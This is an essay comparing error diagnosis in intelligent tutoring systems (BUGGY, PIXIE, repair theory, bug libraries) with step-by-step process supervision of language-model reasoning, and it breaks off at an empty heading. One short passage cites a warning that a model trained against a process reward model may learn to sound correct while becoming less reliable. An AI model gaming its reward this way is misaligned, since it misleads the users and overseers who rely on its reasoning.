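# What Error Diagnosis in Tutoring Systems Can Teach the Supervision of Language-Model Reasoning

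## What do a tutoring system and a supervisor of model reasoning each do?

An intelligent tutoring system is a computer program that gives a student problems, follows the student's work and helps when something goes wrong. Researchers have built them since the late 1960s for school algebra, college physics, database programming and the repair of aircraft electronics. Many try to work out why an answer is wrong as well as whether it is. Developers of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now face a similar task. Their models write out reasoning before they answer, and some developers use a method called process supervision, in which they judge that reasoning step by step and use the judgments to train or select models.

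### One wrong solution

In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006), VanLehn discusses an algebra student who goes from 2 + 3x = 20 to 5x = 20. Suppose the student then divides by 5 and hands in x = 4 instead of the correct answer, x = 6.

A program that checks answers compares the student's 4 with the correct 6 and reports an error. A program that checks steps also locates the error in the move to 5x = 20 and accepts the division that follows as valid. Neither program explains why the student wrote 5x. VanLehn's diagnosis is that the student added the 2 and the 3, reading 2 + 3x as (2 + 3)x, although multiplication comes before addition.

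That diagnosis is useful because it lets the tutor predict the student's answers to other problems. A student who really works this way will turn 4 + 2x = 18 into 6x = 18 and answer 3 instead of 7. A bug is a small, precisely defined fault that produces the same wrong result whenever it applies. If the student knows the rule and was careless once, the error is a slip, and the next equation will probably come out right. The tutor can't tell a bug from a slip by looking at one wrong line.

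The same bug can also go unnoticed. Given 2 + 3x = 5, the student writes 5x = 5 and then x = 1, which is correct because 2 + 3x and 5x are equal when x is 1. An answer-checker passes this solution, and so does a step-checker that only tests whether each line has the same solution as the line before. To catch the bug, a checker has to examine the rule the student used to get from one line to the next.

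### The two loops of a tutor

VanLehn describes tutoring systems as having two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per task and mainly chooses the next task. In Andes, a physics tutor, the student picks from a menu. Other systems keep assigning problems from a unit until the student has mastered it. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, the most widely used system of its kind in 2006, matches problems to the individual student. For example, it might choose a problem that requires many skills the student already has and two that the student still lacks.

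The inner loop runs once per step, where a step is one visible move in a solution, such as a line of algebra. The tutor can mark the step right or wrong, explain the particular error, hint at what to do next, or update its estimate of what the student knows. Andes gives feedback immediately by turning correct steps green and incorrect ones red, whereas SQL-Tutor, which teaches a database language, waits until the student submits a solution. Some teaching programs have no inner loop and respond only to the final answer. VanLehn calls these computer-aided instruction and reserves "intelligent" for systems that have an inner loop.

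Hints usually run from vague to explicit. When a student using Andes can't find the direction of an elevator's acceleration, the first hint is that the elevator is slowing down. The next is the principle that a slowing object accelerates opposite to its direction of motion, and another applies this principle to the elevator. The last, called the "bottom-out" hint, is the step itself, which is to draw the vector straight up.

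A written step shows only part of a student's work. A student who goes from 2.3x = 42.45 to x = 18.46 writes one line, but has divided to get 18.4565 and then rounded. If the student writes x = 18.45 instead, a tutor that treats the line as a single unit can only mark it wrong, while one that represents the rounding separately can direct the student to that operation. The size of the unit judged is called the feedback granularity, and VanLehn advises designers not to make it finer than their teaching can use. There is little point in distinguishing five errors if the tutor responds to all of them in the same way.

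The student model is what a tutoring system stores about a student from one task to the next. VanLehn calls it "nothing more than a fancy grade book". In a tutor with a fixed sequence of tasks, it can be just a pointer to the next task. In the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, it holds an estimate of the student's mastery of each piece of knowledge in the course. Some systems also record incorrect knowledge, such as the habit of adding first, and choose a task to remedy it. The tutor has to infer all this knowledge from the student's steps because it can't observe it directly. When a student fails at a step that needs three pieces of knowledge, the lack of any one of them would explain the failure, so the tutor has to work out which one is missing.

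### Chains of thought and rewards

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes how likely each possible next token is, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes this way before or alongside its answer.

A model's written reasoning can help produce its answer, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this reasoning as a form of working memory. The network has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough series of dependent computations has to pass through the text. The paper adds that other relevant reasoning may never appear there. Faithfulness is the extent to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that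 produced the answer, and nothing in the set-up guarantees it.

Reinforcement learning trains such a model by trial and error. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring solutions become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the basic version, the reward is the only feedback the model gets.

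Outcome supervision bases the reward only on the final answer, while process supervision bases it on judgments of the separate steps. For a solution with steps s₁, …, sₙ, outcome supervision yields one number, R, computed from sₙ. Process supervision yields r₁, …, rₙ, where each number depends on the problem and the steps up to that point. The student's solution above would earn a single 0 under outcome supervision, whereas process supervision would attach a 0 to the line 5x = 20. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares process supervision to a teacher who points at the line where the logic broke down.

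Both terms also cover selecting solutions without training the model that writes them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model to score steps (a process reward model, or PRM) and used its scores to pick the best of many solutions. They attribute the success of step labels to making it easier to find the source of a failure, since a single "wrong" on a long solution doesn't show which line caused it. A tutor already knows which step is faulty and has to work out what knowledge the student is missing.

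A step that follows from an earlier mistake can be hard to label as correct or incorrect. In the algebra example, x = 4 is false, but it follows from the line before. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling only as far as the first incorrect step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, labelled everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, because their labels recorded whether the solution so far was right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses the position of the first error, because correctness may become ambiguous after it.

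One reason to judge steps is that bad reasoning can reach a correct answer, as in the x = 1 solution above. Uesato and colleagues measured how often this happened on grade-school word problems. A model rewarded only for final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among the correct answers, however, human raters found faulty reasoning in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. These figures are rough, since the 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. The models are also long out of date, so the results are now useful mainly as evidence that errors in answers and errors in reasoning can occur separately.

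### Four separate jobs

A tutor or supervisor may have to detect an error, locate it, explain its cause, and change the learner so the error doesn't come back. A system can do some of these jobs without the others. Checking the answer detects errors, and judging each step locates them.

Explanation is harder to define. *VeryTrace* (2026) presents a system that translates a model's reasoning into a formal notation, checks it and reports, for instance, that step 7 violates a particular constraint. A language model can then rewrite the faulty part. The report includes both the location of the error and the requirement that the step broke, but not what led the model to break it. The repair may therefore correct this solution without improving the next one.

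Being good at a subject doesn't make a model good at diagnosing errors in it either. In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) turned 101 documented student errors into buggy rules, which a computer can run to reproduce the errors. They showed language models one wrong solution and asked what the same student would answer on another problem, often in a different form. For example, a student who evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 as 13 should answer 11 when asked for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 north. Three large open-weight models solved 68.5% of problems correctly on average but predicted only 49.3% of the students' answers. When the researchers described the buggy rule in words, the average was 47.5%. So part of the difficulty is probably in applying a wrong rule consistently, and stronger models may well do better.

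People and language models differ most in the last job, changing the learner. VanLehn compares correcting knowledge to debugging software, which involves finding evidence of a bug, identifying it, and fixing it. But only the student can change the student's knowledge, so a tutor can only help. A training algorithm changes a model's weights directly, so it can go from detecting an error to changing the model without an explanation in between.

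A model's behaviour can also change without any training. In *TutorGym*, Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan (2025) had language models act as students in existing tutoring systems and added the tutor's earlier verdicts to each new prompt. The models' error rates over successive problems looked much like those of human students. However, the models' weights did not change, and Weitekamp and colleagues doubt that this counts as learning.

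### What corresponds to what

| Tutoring | Supervision of a language model | Where the match is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Language model | Students have lasting beliefs and habits; a model's errors may or may not be stable bugs |
| Step entered in the tutor's interface | Step in a chain of thought | The interface fixes what counts as a step; in free text, someone has to draw the boundaries |
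| Tutor's inner loop | Step judge, such as a PRM | Designers build knowledge of the subject into a tutor; a PRM learns from labels and makes errors of its own |
| Right-or-wrong mark | Reward for a step | A student thinks about the mark; an algorithm converts the reward into new weights |
| Hint | Reward | A hint has content; a reward is a number |
| Outer loop | Choice of training problems | Fairly close |
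| Student model | Record of what the model fails at | Such a record need not include causes |

Hint and reward are the weakest pairing. In TutorGym, the tutor's verdict on a step becomes a reward of 1 or −1, and a bottom-out hint becomes a worked example with a reward of 1. The pointing and teaching hints that come before the bottom-out hint have no numerical equivalent. A reward is therefore more like Andes's red and green feedback than its hints. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar loss in process supervision, where annotators assess each step but training discards their words and keeps only the score.

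Students and models can both exploit feedback. VanLehn reports that students may guess rapidly until the tutor marks a step correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a process reward model rewards steps for looking plausible, the model being trained may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### Existing links between the fields

Published work already connects tutoring with the training of language models, mostly through hints. Some reinforcement learning methods compare a group of attempts at the same problem and weight each attempt roughly by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds hints so that some attempts succeed. It cites the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development,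 the tasks a learner can manage only with guidance. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) arranges its hints in tiers, much as tutoring systems do.

Too much help is as useless as too little, because the differences in reward also vanish when every attempt succeeds. If the success rate is p, the variance of right-or-wrong rewards is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) describes an earlier system, SEELE, that adjusts the length of its hints to keep the success rate near 50%. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a second language model monitors the training run, identifies the learner's bottlenecks and adds help to the training prompts. When tested without that help, the trained models scored up to 2.0 points higher in average mathematics accuracy than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

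*Not All Prompts Are Equal* (2026) comes closer to error diagnosis. A teacher model receives a student model's reasoning and the reference answer, with instructions to find where the reasoning goes wrong and write a hint that redirects it without revealing the answer. The hint then becomes part of a training prompt. This method covers locating the error and, loosely, explaining it, but it depends entirely on the teacher model's own reading of the student's reasoning.

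Other work transfers methods in the opposite direction, with people as the learners. *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024) uses language models to find the first wrong step in a student's solution and passes a description of it to an AI tutor. *Training Turn-by-Turn Verifiers for Dialogue Tutoring Agents* (2025) combines running estimates of a student's knowledge with a model that ranks the tutor's possible replies. In *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*, Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbot tutors should keep the older systems' running estimates of student knowledge.

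Researchers do not seem to have used tutoring systems' diagnostic methods to supervise language models' free-text reasoning. Keyword searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no paper that does so with either a tutoring system's rule-based model of the skill or its list of conditions that every correct solution must meet. These searches could have missed work in education journals.

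## How can a program infer the faulty procedure behind wrong answers?

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton developed the program BUGGY in the 1970s at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman. It reproduces students' faulty arithmetic procedures so that a teacher or another program can match them against a student's answers. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a student whose teacher believed for much of a school year that the student's errors were random. On a word problem about a road trip, the student correctly set up the sum 2975 + 1828 but answered 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that the student had trouble with word problems too.

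The student's bug was to write down the 1 that should have been carried, and drop the other digit, whenever a column added up to ten or more. From the right, 5 + 8 = 13 became 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 became 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. The student did the same in multiplication, working out 8 × 6 = 48 and writing 4. Brown and colleagues found that students are often very good at following procedures, but follow the wrong ones.

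### A skill as a network of procedures

BUGGY represents a skill as a network of procedures that call one another. The top procedure in the subtraction network subtracts one whole number from another. It calls procedures for lining the numbers up, moving from column to column and subtracting within a column. The procedure for subtracting within a column may call one for borrowing, which calls smaller procedures such as reducing the next digit by one, or crossing out a 0 and writing 9. Several skills can share a procedure, so a fault in it can cause errors in both addition and multiplication.

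When every procedure in the network is the correct version, the network computes correct answers. BUGGY also stores faulty versions, on average two or three for each correct one. When the program swaps in a faulty version and runs the network, it gets the answers that a student with that bug would give.

To diagnose a student who has answered problems p₁, …, pₙ with a₁, …, aₙ, the program computes the answer f_b(pᵢ) that each bug b predicts for each problem, then looks for a bug with f_b(pᵢ) = aᵢ for every i. Correct answers are evidence too, since a bug that predicts an error where the student made none is a poor explanation.

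Many earlier systems described a student as an expert who lacks some pieces of knowledge. This can predict which problems the student will get wrong, but not what the student will write. BUGGY can predict the wrong answers themselves, but only if its designers included the relevant procedure in its network. For example, if a student writes 9s that look like 7s and then misreads them, BUGGY can find the fault only if the network includes a procedure for copying out the problem.

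Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, tried the method on 1,300 school students and a database of 20,000 test items. Collins (1978), in *Explicating the Tacit Knowledge in Teaching and Learning*, gives the outcome for what was a subtraction test in grades four to six. About 40% of the students used essentially correct procedures and about 40% made systematic errors. The errors of the other 20% looked random to the program, and *The Trouble With Error Patterns* puts the share of children whom such systems fail to diagnose at about half. These were the three most common bugs:

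| Bug | Example | Students out of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| When borrowing from a 0, change it to 9 but don't go on to borrow from the column to its left | 103 − 45 = 158 | 107 |
| Subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column | 253 − 118 = 145 | 54 |
| Skip over a 0 when borrowing, and treat 0 − N as N | 204 − 25 = 129 | 34 |

### Choosing problems that separate the bugs

Suppose a student answers 45 to 52 − 17. The student may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, taking 2 from 7 and 1 from 5. Or they may have borrowed to make 12 − 7 = 5 and then forgotten to reduce the 5 in the tens column to 4. Both bugs predict 45, so telling them apart takes a different problem, though changing one digit can be enough.

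| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without reducing the next column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 53 − 17 | 36 | 44 | 46 |
| 58 − 17 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

If the units column has top digit t and a larger bottom digit b, the bug that subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gives b − t, while the bug that borrows gives 10 + t − b. These are equal only when b − t = 5, which holds for 5 of the 45 digit pairs that require borrowing. Any of the other 40 pairs would distinguish the two bugs.

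Both bugs give the correct answer in the last row, because 58 − 17 needs no borrowing. A student with either bug could get full marks on a worksheet of such problems.

Brown and colleagues show how a teacher can go wrong by settling on one explanation too early. Max answers 253 to 437 − 284. He could have borrowed for the tens column and forgotten to take 1 from the 4, or he could have skipped borrowing and subtracted the 3 from the 8. Both mistakes give 253. The teacher assumes the first and tells Max that he forgot to take 1 from the 4 when he borrowed. But Max never borrows, so he doesn't understand the explanation and decides that he must be stupid. When the explanation doesn't change his work, his teacher comes to agree.

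Brown and Burton also turned BUGGY into a game for training teachers. The program simulates a student with a hidden bug, and the players set it problems until they think they have found the fault. They must then answer five new problems exactly as the student would. One team started from the example 17 + 5 = 13 and guessed that the student was adding the carried digit back into the same column. On that theory, the student turned 7 + 5 = 12 into 1 + 2 = 3, then wrote the 1 from 17 in front. The team tried similar problems, such as 18 + 6, and the answers fitted. The theory failed on 21 + 39, which the student answered with 15. The team did not see that the student was adding up all the digits until they tried numbers of different lengths and got 21 for 51 + 1707.

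Twenty-four trainee teachers took a test before and after playing the game for about an hour and a half. Each test included seven sets of wrong answers that a single bug could explain. The trainees fully explained 55 of the 168 sets beforehand and 75 afterwards. There was no comparison group, so practice at taking the test may account for some of the gain. All the trainees could subtract, but they fully explained only about a third of the sets on the first test, which suggests that diagnosis is hard for people.

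A program can choose problems more systematically than the team did by comparing the answers each bug would produce. A test can distinguish two bugs if they produce different answers to at least one of its problems. Brown and Burton used the network to generate diagnostic tests automatically and to judge how well an existing exam would diagnose errors.

Different bugs, however, can give the same answers on every problem. A student who answers 243 to 89 + 64 may be adding each column without carrying and then writing the number of carries, 2, at the front. Or the student may be putting the carried 1 to the left of the 8, making it 18, and then adding 6 to get 24. As Brown and colleagues point out, these two procedures always produce the same answers. A teacher who wants to know which one a student is using therefore has to watch the student work or ask.

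### Combined bugs and slips

A student can have several bugs at once. VanLehn's *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (1983) describes a student who answered 4873 to 7002 − 239. The student skipped the step of changing 0 to 9 when borrowing across zeros, and so borrowed from the 7 three times. That bug alone would still give the correct answer to 34 − 14, which is 20, but the student wrote 24. VanLehn's diagnosis adds a second bug: when the two digits in a column are equal, the student writes that digit instead of 0.

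Burton wrote a program, DEBUGGY, to analyse whole tests automatically. Researchers used it on the work of thousands of students and observed 76 subtraction bugs. If any of these could occur together, there would be 2,850 possible pairs, 70,300 sets of three and about 1.3 million sets of four. The real numbers are smaller because some bugs are alternative versions of the same procedure, but trying every combination soon becomes impractical. DEBUGGY therefore began with single bugs that explained some of the student's wrong answers and built combinations from those.

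This shortcut can miss a bug that shows up only in the presence of another. Scott (1995), in *MADLab*, reports that Burton had met this problem and called it "hiding". For example, a student might have two of BUGGY's bugs, lining numbers up on the left instead of the right and subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. Given 185 − 75, the student puts the 7 under the 1 and the 5 under the 8, and gets 635. On its own, the smaller-from-larger bug predicts the correct answer to this problem, 110. A search that keeps only bugs with some evidence of their own would therefore discard it, even though it is needed to explain 635.

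Slips also make bugs hard to identify. A student who follows a bug faithfully but thinks that 7 − 3 is 5 will give an answer that the bug doesn't predict. In *Repair Theory*, which explains bugs as students' improvised ways around steps they can't carry out, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accept a bug only if it accounts for every answer on a test. This makes a chance match very unlikely, but taken literally, it would rule out a genuine bug after one slip, so a program has to tolerate some mismatches. It also has to avoid explaining slips by adding more bugs, because a large enough combination will fit almost anything. Programs therefore usually prefer explanations that match many answers with few bugs.

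Scott tested how much the interactions between bugs matter, using the errors of students learning Prolog, a programming language. A simple search that starts with one set of bugs and repeatedly makes the best single change was good enough in the vast majority of cases, so the search may be easier in practice than the number of combinations suggests. Scott is cautious about this because the Prolog data included too few hard cases for a proper test.

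### Rules, mal-rules and their order

Derek Sleeman's Leeds Modelling System (LMS) and its successor PIXIE apply the same general idea to algebra. *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988) explains how PIXIE builds its faulty models. Each model is an ordered list of rules for changing an equation, some correct and some buggy. Sleeman called the buggy ones mal-rules.

For 2x + 4 = 9, the correct rules move the 4 to the right-hand side as −4, which gives 2x = 5, and then divide by 2 to get x = 5/2. If a mal-rule moves the 4 across without changing its sign, the remaining steps give 2x = 13 and x = 13/2.

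A student model can also produce wrong answers when its rules are all correct but in the wrong order. Given 2x = 3 × 4 + 5, a model that multiplies before adding gets 2x = 17. If the adding rule comes first in the list, the model gets 2x = 3 × 9 = 27. The student who turned 2 + 3x into 5x might have this kind of bug. PIXIE can represent it by reordering the rules, without a special rule for the error.

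PIXIE generates its models before any student uses it. It starts with the correct list of rules for a type of problem and substitutes mal-rules in every combination. With three rules, two of which have one mal-rule each, this gives four models. If the order of two of the rules matters, there are eight. The number of models grows quickly as designers add mal-rules, and an early version ran out of memory. The program therefore removes rules that can never apply. For example, if a model adds 3 and 4x to make 7x, a later rule that rearranges 3 + 4x can't apply. The program also removes models that produce the same working as another model.

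The program then runs the remaining models on its set of problems and stores their answers. During a lesson, it only has to look up the student's answer. This makes diagnosis fast but limits it to mal-rules that researchers have already collected from tests and interviews. PIXIE saves the answers it can't match so researchers can study them and add new mal-rules by hand.

An answer can match several models, just as 45 did for 52 − 17. Moore and Sleeman give two faulty ways of solving 3x + 4x = 21. Both students separate the numbers from the x's and write 2x + 7 = 21. The first subtracts 7 from both sides to get 2x = 14, but divides only the left side by 2 and ends with x = 14. The second moves the 7 across without changing its sign, gets 2x = 28, divides correctly and also ends with x = 14. The problem 6x + 3x = 36 would distinguish the two methods, because the first gives x = 27 and the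 second gives x = 22.5. Moore and Sleeman wrote a program to find such problems, but separating all the models became harder as the number of mal-rules grew.

The student's intermediate lines can help identify the faulty procedure. A student who answers x = 19 to 3x + 4 = 19 could have got there in at least three ways. If the student has also written 7x = 19, only one of PIXIE's models fits. On harder problems, as many as 12 models can give the same answer. When the working doesn't narrow the models to one, PIXIE asks the student to redo the problem and show more steps. If several models still fit, it displays up to three of them and asks whether any resembles what the student did.

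A student's own report is not always a reliable check on a diagnosis. Even when a model reached a student's answer, the student often rejected it because it showed more detail than they had used, or a different style of working. One student went straight from 7x = 6 to x = 7/6, and another subtracted terms without writing out the zeros that PIXIE included. If the student rejects the diagnosis, PIXIE reteaches the problem. It explains the particular error only if the student agrees, and that explanation may or may not help more than reteaching.

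### Probabilities and program synthesis

PIXIE diagnosed each problem separately, so a student's earlier errors had no effect on the next diagnosis. Bayesian inference offers a way to combine the evidence. It starts with a probability for each possible procedure h, before the student has answered anything, and updates it using the answers:

P(h | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(h) × P(a₁ | h) × … × P(aₙ | h)

The formula assumes that the student keeps using the same procedure and that slips on different problems are independent.

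In the subtraction example, suppose for illustration that 90% of students subtract correctly, 5% take the smaller digit from the larger and 5% borrow without reducing the next column. Suppose also that students give the answer their procedure produces 90% of the time, and that slips are spread evenly over a hundred other answers, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.1%. If a student answers 45 to 52 − 17, each bug has a probability of about 49.5%, and there is about a 1% chance that the student subtracts correctly but slipped. If the student then answers 44 to 53 − 17, the probability of the smaller-from-larger bug rises to about 99.9%.

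If the student gave an answer that none of the procedures predicts, the program would multiply all three probabilities by the same small number, leaving their proportions unchanged. One slip therefore doesn't rule out a bug, whereas under exact matching it would. The program can also use this calculation to choose problems. It can work out in advance that another problem like 52 − 17 wouldn't help identify the student's bug, while 53 − 17 would leave little doubt about which one it is.

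Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths have applied this approach to the steps students write when solving equations. Their method treats each step as a choice that depends on what the student believes the rules of algebra are, and infers those beliefs from the steps. It still needs a description of the possible misunderstandings, and it assigns zero probability to any misunderstanding outside that description.

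Program synthesis reduces this dependence on a list. A synthesis system searches for a program that turns example inputs into their corresponding outputs. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman et al., 2018) uses the technique to infer how students have wrongly combined basic skills into a larger procedure. Given 52 − 17 = 45 and 53 − 17 = 44, for example, such a search could arrive at "subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column" even if nobody had catalogued that bug. The designers still have to choose the basic skills the search can combine. And when there are only a few answers, many programs will fit them, so diagnosis still requires problems on which those programs give different answers.

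### Language models that infer misconceptions

Language models can describe a misconception in ordinary words, so the designer doesn't have to write a network, a set of mal-rules or a list of basic skills. Checking whether the description is right is harder. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) presents a method, MISTAKE, that tests each proposed misconception by trying to recreate the student's answer from it.

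In one of Ross and Andreas's examples, the task is to find the range of the numbers 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27. A language model generates plausible wrong answers, such as 17. A second model receives the question and the answer 17 and suggests a misconception that would explain it, perhaps that the range is the largest number in the list. A third model then plays a student with that misconception. It is given the question, the possible answers and the misconception, but not which answer the misconception is meant to explain. If it also answers 17, the explanation passes their cycle-consistency check.

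A vague explanation usually fails to reproduce the wrong answer. "Does not subtract the smallest number from the largest" is true of almost every student who gets the question wrong. When the method produced this description from the answer 2, the simulated student subtracted the last number from the first and answered 12 instead of 2.

Ross and Andreas gave more weight to the examples that passed when training two models, one that infers misconceptions and one that simulates students. They then had the trained models generate new examples, and repeated the process for four rounds. Both models started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Apart from a few handwritten examples in the prompts, the method needed no data on human errors.

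For evaluation, Ross and Andreas used a set of 1,857 school mathematics questions in which expert teachers had written the wrong options and labelled many of them with misconceptions. The gains were uneven:

- Given a misconception, the untrained model picked the matching wrong answer 40.8% of the time, and the trained one 44.4%. Guessing among four options would give 25%.
- Given a wrong answer, the model had to describe the misconception, and the researchers ranked all the misconceptions in the dataset by their similarity to its description. A description scored 1/p if the expert's label came in position p, or 0 if it was not in the first 25. The average rose from 0.178 to 0.204.
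- When the models made up wrong answers to questions, 22.6% of them matched one of the experts' options. Among the answers that passed the consistency check, 37.1% did.

The check seems to account for much of the benefit. The version of the method without it and the version that trained only the student simulator were both among the worst at simulating students. The check also improved the answers that larger models made up, without further training. For GPT-4.1, the share of these answers that matched an expert's option rose from 44.7% to 49.0%.

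GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions correctly but, when given a misconception, picked the matching wrong answer only 66.3% of the time. Newer models have since overtaken it, and the gap may well be smaller now. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in the models they tested.

MISTAKE's consistency check can't distinguish between bugs that produce the same wrong answer, an ambiguity that Brown and Burton dealt with by choosing better problems. Given 52 − 17 = 45, a model could propose either the smaller-from-larger bug or borrowing without reducing the next column. Both would pass, because a faithful simulation of either one gives 45. The check shows only that a misconception could have produced an answer, and MISTAKE applies it to one answer at a time. The evaluation has a similar limit, because the labels record which misconception an expert associates with a wrong option, not how a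 particular student arrived at it. BUGGY's game was a stricter test because a player had to use the diagnosis to predict the same student's answers to five new problems.

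## How complete and stable are catalogues of student errors?

A program that matches wrong answers against a bug library can fail because the student's bug is missing from the library, or because the student doesn't keep to one bug long enough for the program to recognise it. Researchers found both problems in subtraction, one of the skills they have studied most closely.

### How many errors a library explains

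Young and O'Shea (1981) modelled subtraction as a set of rules, each with a condition and an action, and changed the set to reproduce children's errors. Most of the changes were simple ones that left out a rule or added one from a different arithmetical task. For example, a child who answers 33 to 50 − 23 may be treating 0 − 3 like 0 + 3. The model accounted for about two thirds of the errors ten-year-olds made on more than 1,500 problems, not counting mistakes in number facts such as 7 − 3 = 5.

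The results are worse if one counts children instead of errors. In *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992), Michael Orey and John Burton (not the Burton who worked on BUGGY) reviewed subtraction programs and estimated that they fail to diagnose about half of the children.

Both figures can be right, because diagnosing a child means explaining most of that child's errors together. Suppose a child makes three errors and each has an independent two-thirds chance of matching an entry in the library. The chance that all three match is 8/27, or about 30%. The true rate should be higher, because real errors aren't independent and one bug can cause all three. But the share of errors a program explains will tend to overstate the share of children it can diagnose.

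Bug libraries take a lot of work to build. Besides the 76 subtraction bugs that researchers found with DEBUGGY, VanLehn lists studies that found 68 bugs in adding fractions, 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers, and several dozen in solving simple equations. Most of the entries are rare. *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson, 1989) puts the number of subtraction bugs at over 100 and gives frequencies for the eleven most common. The top four account for 282 of the 394 cases listed, and the eleventh for 12. A designer therefore gets most of the benefit from the first few entries, and then has to search through many tests to find each new one.

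By 1980, Brown and VanLehn were finding few new bugs in the tests they analysed and thought their subtraction catalogue was nearly stable. If so, missing entries are probably only part of the reason half the children went undiagnosed.

### Whether a library transfers to other students

A library that is nearly complete for one group of students may suit another badly. Among Brown and Burton's 1,300 students, changing a 0 to 9 without borrowing from the next column was about twice as common as the smaller-from-larger bug. In the frequencies that Langley and colleagues take from VanLehn's data, smaller-from-larger ranks first with 124 cases, and the 0-to-9 bug ranks eighth with 15. Age may account for some of the difference, because Brown and Burton's students were in grades four to six, while VanLehn also tested third graders, who were still learning to borrow. A program that took its starting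 probabilities from one set of students would often guess wrong about the other.

In *Algebra Mal-Rules and Cognitive Accounts of Error* (1990), Payne and Squibb compared the algebra errors of pupils from different schools and found that the mal-rules that explained one group's errors overlapped only partly with those that explained another's. A designer who wants good coverage may therefore have to collect errors from the students who will use the tutor.

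*Error Patterns in the Simplification of Polynomial Expressions* found that school grades differed more in how often errors occurred than in the types of error. Its types were broad, such as sign errors and errors with exponents. Two classes can both make many sign errors while following quite different mal-rules, so this result doesn't conflict with Payne and Squibb's.

Differences between schools make sense if bugs depend on what students have been shown. Students with the bug Always-Borrow-Left borrow from the leftmost column of the problem instead of the next column to the left. VanLehn traces it to textbooks that introduce borrowing with two-column problems, in which the next column is also the leftmost. Students who see only those examples can't tell which of the two the teacher means. A 1926 list of children's bad habits in arithmetic already included this bug. If VanLehn's explanation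 is right, the bug should persist wherever lessons begin with two-column problems and be less common among students who learn from other examples.

### Impasses and repairs

A library records bugs but doesn't explain why students have those particular ones. Brown and VanLehn's repair theory is an attempt to derive them from a smaller set of causes. It starts with a student whose procedure is incomplete, perhaps because the student hasn't yet been taught part of it or has forgotten part of it. On some problems, the procedure requires a step that the student can't carry out, which Brown and VanLehn call an impasse. A computer program would stop there, but a student taking a test usually improvises a way to continue, called a repair.

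Take 527 − 164, where the correct answer is 363, and a student who doesn't know how to borrow. The units column gives 3. In the tens column, the student has to take 6 from 2 and is stuck. Brown and VanLehn describe four repairs, each of which produces a different bug:

| Repair | What the student does in the tens column | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | Leaves it blank and goes on to the hundreds | 4_3 |
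| Quit | Gives up on the problem | 3 |
| Swap the digits | Takes 2 from 6 | 443 |
| Go back to counting | Reasons that taking 6 from 2 leaves nothing, and writes 0 | 403 |

A bug library needs four entries for these students, even though they all lack the same piece of knowledge. The repairs are general tactics that have little to do with subtraction. Brown and VanLehn made it a principle that any repair can apply to any impasse. This stops a theorist from inventing a special repair for every awkward bug, because the theorist must then predict that students will use it at all the other impasses too, and some of those predictions will be absurd.

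To test the theory, Brown and VanLehn removed rules one at a time from a model of correct subtraction and applied every repair to the resulting impasses. This generated 33 procedures. One was correct, and 21 were bugs that students were known to have. Another ten were bugs that nobody had yet observed, which Brown and VanLehn treated as predictions. The last was a procedure that no student would plausibly follow, because it borrows perfectly, even across zeros, but answers only the units column. When they first ran the test in September 1979, 16 of the procedures were known bugs. By December the number had reached 21, so some of the predictions had been confirmed.

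Those 21 were less than a quarter of the 89 bugs in the catalogue at the time. Brown and VanLehn could raise the total to 43 by letting impasses occur under nine extra conditions, such as a 0 at the top of a column. They left these conditions out of the theory because they had picked them to fit the data and considered them nearly as ad hoc as a list of bugs. They also accepted that the theory would not produce one bug that students do show, the blank in the first row of the table. The theory includes a check that rejects answers with a gap in the middle, which it needs to rule out an implausible procedure in which a student takes 1 from the next column, fails to add ten to the current one, and then leaves its answer blank.

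Repair theory supplements the bug library by explaining how one gap in a student's knowledge can produce many different bugs. It also implies that a student with such a gap may choose different repairs at different times.

### Bugs that change during a test

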